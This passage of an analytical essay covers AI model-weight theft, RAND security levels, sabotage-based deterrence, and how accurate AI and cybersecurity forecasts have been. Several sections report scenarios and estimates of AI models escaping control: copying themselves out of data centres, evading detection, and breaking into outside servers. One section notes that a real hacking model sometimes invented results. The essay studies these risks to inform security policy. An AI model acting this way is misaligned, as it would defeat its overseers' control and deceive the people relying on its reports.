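At the end, a rival that had stolen nothing would need two years to reach the leader's current position, while one that had stolen from the leader would need five months, or two months if it had as many computers as the leader. The leader is still ahead in every case, so a theft doesn't necessarily determine who wins.

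Aschenbrenner worries that a country with a lead of only one or two months wouldn't have time to make a dangerous system safe, as it would with a lead of one or two years. Anthropic recently gave an example of how such time might be used. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay in January if safety and security have not improved enough. A six-week delay uses up about a ninth of a one-year lead, but all of a six-week lead.

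### Doubts about the theft story

A rival may not need to steal anything, because the best open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind the closed ones in AISI's hacking tests. Stealing a released model would therefore gain a rival roughly that much time. An unreleased model would be worth more, especially if it speeds up research.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, training a cheaper model on the original model's answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that companies may find direct attempts fairly easy to stop. Stopping a rival from buying other people's conversations with the model is harder. A company could therefore lose part of its lead to distillation even if its weights were perfectly secure.

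Kannegieter questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's date. If AGI takes decades, a model stolen in 2027 will be obsolete long before it matters, and companies can improve their security gradually. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead to his framing, arguing that presenting AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous world he describes. If Washington says that whoever wins will dominate, Beijing has more reason to steal. This objection doesn't make the laboratories any safer from spies, who were active long before Aschenbrenner wrote, but it is a reason to seek agreements between governments as well as better security.

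### RAND's five security levels

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both draw on RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop. The budgets below come from Dean's (2025) summary in *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to *AI 2027*.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's typical resources |
|---|---|---|
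| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

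At level 3, a company limits how many people can access the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 relies on hardware for the most important protections, including a limit on how fast data can leave. At level 5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

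The report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weakness against another. A company that guards its main servers well can still have its weights stolen if someone leaves a copy on a less secure machine.

Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Dean asks whether an attacker could take the weights within two months, which for a ten-terabyte file would mean sending out an average of about two megabytes per second. If the hardware allowed only one megabyte per second, the theft would take almost four months, giving defenders more time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail or severely hamper normal work.

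Limits like this can't protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit into a kilobyte or an employee's memory. Dean says that stealing them takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own figures, one kilobyte for the secrets and two terabytes a month for the weights, give a ratio of about two billion.

### Where the laboratories stand in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. A company below that level may be unable to stop a well-organised criminal group. By either account, the companies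 can't reliably keep out nation-state hackers.

A recent arrest illustrates how an attacker might start. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. But a recorder in a meeting room is much better suited to stealing plans or algorithmic secrets than terabytes of weights, so those secrets could have been exposed even if the weights were safe.

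Researchers from the security start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's systems. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports their claim that AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Salary records and internal messages could still help a foreign intelligence service decide which employee to bribe, and RAND counts insiders among the main threats to weights.

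AI companies are recruiting former intelligence staff to counter state espionage, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. An industry group, the SL5 Task Force, wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would put model weights in enclaves whose wiring physically restricts outgoing data. Staff would carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. Work on buildings and specialised chips has to begin years ahead. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether companies could still train one model across several distant sites.

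The essay *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that protection against states would considerably slow both safety research and the research that makes models more capable. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because a 10% slowdown may hurt one company in competition with others even if the country would gain from all of them accepting it.

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy shows the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version in February. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company now argues some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include RAND's level 4. If the December reports are right, Anthropic recommends security at least one level above its own.

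Many specialists doubt that companies will solve this alone. Dean reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Seventeen agreed that no company would achieve level 5 without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help, and 21 thought a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other specialists.

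### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give security almost the opposite role. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They consider what would happen if one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. That state might come to dominate all the others, or it might lose control of the system, which could harm everyone.

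Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project in time. They could corrupt its training with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should risk racing for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities. They also want to keep model weights away from terrorists.

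Aschenbrenner wants data centres that no foreign state can penetrate. If states sabotaged each other's AI projects, such a data centre would be dangerous, because rivals who couldn't hack it might have to choose between bombing it and accepting defeat.

A threat of sabotage deters only if the other side believes the sabotage would work, and *AI 2027* gives some reasons to doubt that it would. After the theft, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Dean forecasts that by December 2027 American sabotage would slow DeepCent's research by 40%, while Chinese sabotage would slow OpenBrain's by 5%. Ten months of work would then take DeepCent almost 17 months and OpenBrain about ten and a half. China's threat of a two-week delay would do little to deter the United States if it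 expected to win.

Governments must also know when to act. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not a better algorithm running inside it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, pointed out that, unlike a missile launch, AI progress is gradual and offers no obvious red line. A government might attack too early or too late, or mistake an ordinary software failure for sabotage and retaliate.

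*Implications of the AI security gap* warns that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe. If an attacker corrupts a model's training undetected, the owner may use a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

Security experts tend to want protection from sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from companies, governments and elsewhere to rank possible projects, and they ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. Several of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which they disclose could profit from some of the recommendations. If such a strategy succeeded, it would remove the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on.

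### Can anyone contain a faster mind?

Older forecasts focus less on who owns the most advanced technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but doubted that they could keep it confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. Every 32 seconds of the guards' time would give the prisoner the equivalent of a year to plan, and eventually the prisoner could offer them helpful advice that would also make escape possible.

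Dean asked ten workshop participants how good at hacking an AI would have to be to copy itself out of a data centre with level 4 security. They said it would need to manage tasks that take a top team of five people about 300 days. He forecasts a 30% chance that OpenBrain's best model could escape in December 2027, even with level 5 security, partly because AI would by then be writing much of the security software. These are guesses from a very small group, but they explain why the SL5 draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat.

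Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, worried more about what people would do with new technologies. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation, but in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) he argued that engineered organisms, self-copying machines and intelligent robots might need little more than knowledge, so small groups could cause enormous destruction. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, but admitted that checking whether everyone had done so would mean a loss of privacy.

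Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected technology to keep advancing exponentially, disagreed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought broad bans would drive research underground, and preferred to speed up work on defences. His example was the computer virus, which people had feared would destroy computer networks. Protective software improved along with the viruses and kept the damage tolerable. Kurzweil recognised that the comparison is limited because computer viruses are rarely lethal. Unlike deaths in an epidemic, the damage they do to a computer can be undone by restoring a backup.

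### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gave the most systematic version of Joy's fear in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials.

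Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have little ability to stop individuals before they act, and states have no effective way to solve global problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

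Ordinary policing would not be enough, as a rough calculation shows. If one person in a million wanted to use a household bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 would-be attackers. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. To expect fewer than one attack, they would have to stop more than 99.98%.

Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone permanently wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He uses it to show what preventing a disaster might require if such an invention appeared. He doesn't recommend building it now, and acknowledges that a government could abuse it. Surveillance of individuals wouldn't help if the danger came from governments, for example if a weapon gave an advantage to whichever one struck first. Bostrom thinks preventing that would require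 stronger global governance.

Even very accurate surveillance would harm many innocent people. If eight billion people are awake for 16 hours a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million of those hours, officers receive 128,000 false alarms daily. They would have to investigate each one quickly, because a missed attack could destroy a city.

The surveillance system could also become a catastrophe itself. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a lasting world dictatorship would be among the worst possible outcomes, and that better surveillance would make one easier to sustain. A government with recordings of everyone's conversations could stop opposition before it started, and the recordings would also attract thieves.

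Other critics doubt that prevention requires surveillance. One invention can protect against the dangers of another, much as vaccines protect against diseases. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slower change and prefer to strengthen society's defences. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies first, but his hypothesis would be true if even one black ball had no defence.

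Surveillance might also become less intrusive. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, describes ways to answer one question about data without revealing the rest. Similarly, a dog trained to smell explosives can alert airport police to a bomb without revealing the medicine or letters in a suitcase. A device that worked this way would protect people much better than a stored recording of their lives, provided they could check that it did nothing else. However, a government that controlled the software could later change the question.

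### Institutions that can't keep pace

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century's inventions and crises arriving ten times as fast, with people still thinking and deciding at normal speed. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

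The same compression would turn CISA's three-day deadline for the most urgent patches into about seven hours, which could pass overnight. If a legislature took two years to pass a surveillance law, the world would change in that time as much as it once did in 20. Physical security is slow too. In Dean's poll, 15 of 27 participants doubted that a whole AI project could reach level 5 within six months, even if the US government made it the top defence priority with a budget of more than $100 billion.

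Governments can use AI to analyse evidence and draft rules faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, so people should prepare in advance. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster. If experiments and factories slow technology as much as elections and court cases slow institutions, governments would have less catching up to do.

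### Where are ordinary people?

Of these works, Bostrom's deals most directly with the privacy of the general public, and Joy's mentions that enforcement would reduce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat surveillance mainly as something that could help a small group keep power. The theft forecasts discuss surveillance only of employees. Aschenbrenner wants research staff to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Dean expects OpenBrain to cut the number of employees with privileged access from 2,000 to 100 during 2027, and to have superhuman AI watch those who remain.

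Customers hardly appear in these plans. RAND's levels rate how well a company protects its weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still fail to protect the conversations in which millions of people described their illnesses and debts. The October intrusion at Anthropic exposed some customers' details but not the weights. In the forecasts, that is a minor incident, if it counts at all.

Some of this neglect is deliberate. Bengio and colleagues covered privacy in the 2025 edition of their safety report, but narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks at the frontier of AI and left privacy to other assessments, such as a United Nations panel's. A narrower scope makes each report more manageable, but a reader who wants to know how rapid progress will affect both security and privacy has to combine forecasts that make different assumptions.

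Forecasters could predict privacy risks much as they predict hacking ability. Dean gives dated forecasts of future models' hacking ability, the security of their weights and the number of spies at OpenBrain. He gives none for the cost of finding a stranger's address or the share of anonymous writers an AI agent could identify, although researchers have since measured both kinds of ability. If the price of the $16 investigation that matched professional detectives halved every year, it would be 50 cents after five years, and investigating a million people would cost $500,000. People could use a forecast of that price to estimate how long the expense and effort of investigating them will protect their privacy.

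## How accurate have forecasts about AI and security been?

Some forecasts about AI and security can already be checked, either because they came due in 2025 or 2026 or because events have overtaken them. It is too early to score predictions for 2027.

The table lists the most specific forecasts. Two come from a survey scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Many of the survey's 421 participants were early in their AI careers, and they generally expected rapid progress. The forecasts of yearly CVE totals come from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, and from the website CVEForecast.org. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports FIRST's February figures, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) gives the June revision. Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE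 Program* (2026) cites the September projection.

| Forecast made | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | AI scores 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest tasks, by the end of the year (survey median) | 82% | Too low |
| Around the start of 2025 | 60% chance that OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises from low to medium (survey median) | It rose | Right, but not confident |
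| 2025 | A leading model is a good hacker by late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Claude did most of the tactical work in a real hacking campaign | Roughly right |
| 2025 | The leading American AI company reaches RAND's security level 3 by mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3 in December | Probably too hopeful |
| November 2025 | The cyber time horizon doubles every 8 months (AISI's estimate, extended forward) | 4.7 months by AISI's February estimate; spring models beat that too | Too slow |
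| February 2026 | 59,427 CVEs in 2026, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (FIRST) | About 98,000 to 100,000 by mid-November | Median too low; range right so far |
| June 2026 | About 66,000 CVEs in 2026 (FIRST) | Passed in mid-September | Too low |
| September 2026 | 96,000 CVEs in 2026 (CVEForecast.org) | Passed by mid-November | Too low |

The last three rows are not independent, because the same surge in disclosures upset all three forecasts.

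### Why the CVE forecasts were too low

FIRST's February median initially looked accurate. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, a pace that would give about 61,000 in a full year. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, then fitted a new model to data up to 30 April and forecast 65,632 CVEs for the year, close to the figure FIRST announced in June. Extending the March and April pace through December gives almost the same total.

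Gamblin's model forecast 5,736 CVEs for September 2026, but DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) found 15,074 in the US National Vulnerability Database for that month.

Gamblin had attributed most of the growth up to April to record-keeping. GitHub accounted for more than half of the increase over the previous year, largely because it was assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already catalogued. He concluded that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". He expected AI-assisted searches to matter much more in the second half of the year, but his model used only past counts, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only three weeks before his data ended. Cornelißen reports that by November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought AI searches were causing most of the surge.

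A widely repeated figure makes the February forecast look less accurate than it was. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts CVE volume more than 46% above the original forecast. Gamblin's data show that this figure compares the actual counts with a monthly model whose forecasts totaled 43,757 for the year, rather than with FIRST's published median of 59,427. The June forecast was 11% above that median.

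The number of CVEs published this year passed September's full-year projection of 96,000 within about eight weeks. More than 67,000 were already public by 18 September, so the projection implied about 280 a day for the rest of the year, well below September's average of about 500. If CVE.ICU's mid-November total is comparable with the September count, the average after the projection was almost 540 a day.

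FIRST's February range has been more accurate, partly because its upper limit is almost four times its lower limit. At the time, FIRST also called 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026). But even the February range may be too low. At 540 CVEs a day for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about 123,000, above the range's upper limit of 117,673.

Forecasters now disagree about whether the surge will last. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos expects it to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. Talos compares it with format string flaws, a class of programming mistake that emerged in 2000. Discoveries of these flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. DefectDojo calls the surge "the new normal" and cites curl's Daniel Stenberg, who has said that each new round of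 AI scanning turns up more bugs.

The format string comparison is weaker if better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, or if developers add flaws faster than AI removes them. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Talos recommends Cisco's security tools and DefectDojo is bringing an AI code-analysis service to market.

### Capability arrived sooner than most people expected

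The survey's forecasters did worse on Cybench than on the other four AI benchmarks. Epoch AI read the explanations a few dozen of them gave and suggested two reasons. Some thought the tasks sounded hard, and they didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

The same people predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best result was 81%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

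Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern in 18 months of forecasts about AI in general. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

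Todd's own forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who planned around AISI's November estimate of an eight-month doubling time would also have underestimated progress, although AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction". But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

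*AI 2027* did well partly because its writers took fast progress seriously. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. By late 2025 in the story, the training that teaches a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. That fits the campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025, although the real model sometimes invented results. The story also puts China's leading company six months behind in mid-2026. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar margin, four to seven months.

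The forecast was probably too optimistic about defence. It predicted that the leading American company would be at security level 2 in early 2026 and level 3 by the middle of the year, but the two real companies may still be below level 3 in December.

Outsiders can't score some other predictions in the story, such as the one that Chinese intelligence agencies would step up plans to steal model weights in mid-2026. In the story, Agent-2 may be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection by January 2027. OpenAI's models showed part of that ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's tests of evasion.

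Broad predictions are easier to get right. In 2018 researchers wrote scenarios for cybersecurity in 2025. *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) credits them with anticipating that AI and semiconductors would become geopolitical assets. The scenarios missed the importance of skilled people moving between countries. They could help a government choose what to study, but they are too general for a hospital to use in estimating how many patches to expect.

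### Did people overestimate the wave of breaches?

Warnings about harm are harder to score because few include both a number and a date. Hendrix and Faler found at least 25 names for the surge in vulnerabilities and its consequences. Google's Sandra Joyce correctly warned Congress in June of "a deluge of vulnerabilities". "Breachpocalypse" refers to the feared next stage, a wave of break-ins. In October the data company Dataminr questioned whether that wave was arriving, but the word has no agreed threshold, so no number of breaches would prove the warning right or wrong.

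State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a more testable forecast, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, State of AI Report graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Some of those predictions were much bolder than others, so the 48% graded as correct can't be used as the chance of a theft.

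In the available data, exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure. Hinton reports that published CVEs rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of known exploited flaws rose 37%. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws covered by Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 covered by its October release.

A year earlier, exploitation grew much faster than disclosures. Rapid7 found that the number of newly disclosed, serious flaws confirmed to have been exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, while total disclosures grew by only about 18%. If either can double without a similar rise in the other, a forecast of one is a poor guide to the other.

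Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and the number of disclosures, but nobody has shown that they overestimated breaches, because there are few numerical forecasts to check and no good count of victims. Some signs of harm are getting worse. In September, Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline "Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026", and the Binance theft the following month cost about $6.3 billion. Neither shows how much of the harm AI caused.

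### Why harm can grow more slowly than capability

Finding a flaw is only part of a profitable crime. For example, a hypothetical ransomware gang might spend 40 hours breaking into each victim's systems and 60 hours negotiating, collecting the ransom and hiding the money. If AI made the break-in 200 times faster, the gang would still need just over 60 hours per victim instead of 100, so it could attack only about 1.7 times as many victims as before.

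AI also doesn't automatically create more people who want to commit crimes, or more victims able to pay. A spy who wants to hack 20 particular embassies may have no interest in hacking more. But these limits can weaken. If AI also cut the gang's other work from 60 hours to ten, the number of victims would rise almost tenfold. Progress in hacking might therefore seem to have little effect on crime for years, until progress in another skill caused a sudden increase.

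Attackers also don't need most of the new flaws. Cisco Talos points out in *Don't swing at everything* (2026) that they reuse a few working exploits against many organisations. Of the exploited flaws it was tracking in mid-2026, 46% dated from 2025 or earlier.

Many of the extra flaws may also be less dangerous. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical roughly halved as the total rose.

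Defenders' responses make forecasts of harm especially hard to judge. If a bank responds to a warning by hiring 1,000 contractors and patching its systems, the predicted break-ins may never happen. The warning then looks exaggerated, even though ignoring it would have been a mistake. But a lack of break-ins could also mean attackers were never interested. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that did and didn't act on the warning, which the published counts don't allow.

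Finally, evidence of harm takes time to appear. CISA adds a flaw to its list only once it has evidence of an attack, so it may not add some flaws disclosed in autumn 2026 until much later. Victims may not know anyone has broken in. The intruders at Equifax stayed for 76 days, and spies usually try to stay longer. A wave of break-ins that began in October might therefore not show up clearly in the data until well into 2027.

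### Planning when the doubling time may be wrong

A small error in a doubling time becomes a large one over a long plan. If capability doubles every d months, it grows over three years by a factor of

2^(36/d).

AISI's November estimate of an 8-month doubling time implies growth of 2^4.5, or about 23-fold, over three years. Its February estimate of 4.7 months implies 2^7.66, or about 200-fold. The table shows how the gap grows for a plan based on the November estimate if the February estimate is correct.

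| Time since the plan began | Growth planned for | Actual growth | Actual growth divided by planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 8-fold | 34-fold | 4.3 |
| 36 months | 23-fold | 202-fold | 8.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Starting from that level, an organisation following the plan would prepare for models that can do six hours of expert work after three years, but the models would actually manage about 54 hours. They would pass the six-hour mark after 21 months, so for the last 15 months of the plan they would exceed what the organisation had prepared for.

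Replacing the doubling time of 8 months with 4.7 months does not solve the problem, because AISI's range for the newer estimate, 4.1 to 5.0 months, implies anywhere from 440-fold to 147-fold growth over three years. Progress could also slow down. Checking the estimate every six months is safer than trusting any single figure, because an error as large as AISI's would then make the plan wrong by a factor of only 1.4 before someone could correct it.

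Planners also shouldn't treat growth in capability as growth in harm. A company that budgeted for 200 times as many break-ins would waste money it could have spent on replacing old systems, and rushing every patch can cause outages. Capability measurements are more useful for identifying protections that may soon fail, such as those that depend on attackers needing weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Records of exploitation are a better guide to which flaws to fix first.

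Cisco Talos suggests using EPSS, a scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon. Of about 3,700 flaws with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10, 95% had an estimated chance of being exploited soon below 5%. Only 32 had a chance of at least 50%, and 25 of those were already on CISA's list. That overlap is encouraging but doesn't prove that EPSS predicts attacks, because the scores may reflect attacks that were already known.

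Promises with fixed deadlines need similar care. Hinton notes that insurers often ask how quickly a company patches critical flaws. Before June, Microsoft disclosed an average of about 100 flaws of all kinds a month, but its October release included 85 critical ones. A company that promised in January to fix every critical flaw within a week may no longer be able to do so.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, today's best closed models already show what attackers will soon be able to run on their own machines. Planners may therefore not need a doubling time to forecast the next few months. That lag gives a hospital enough time to take an old scanner off the internet, but perhaps not to buy and install a new one.
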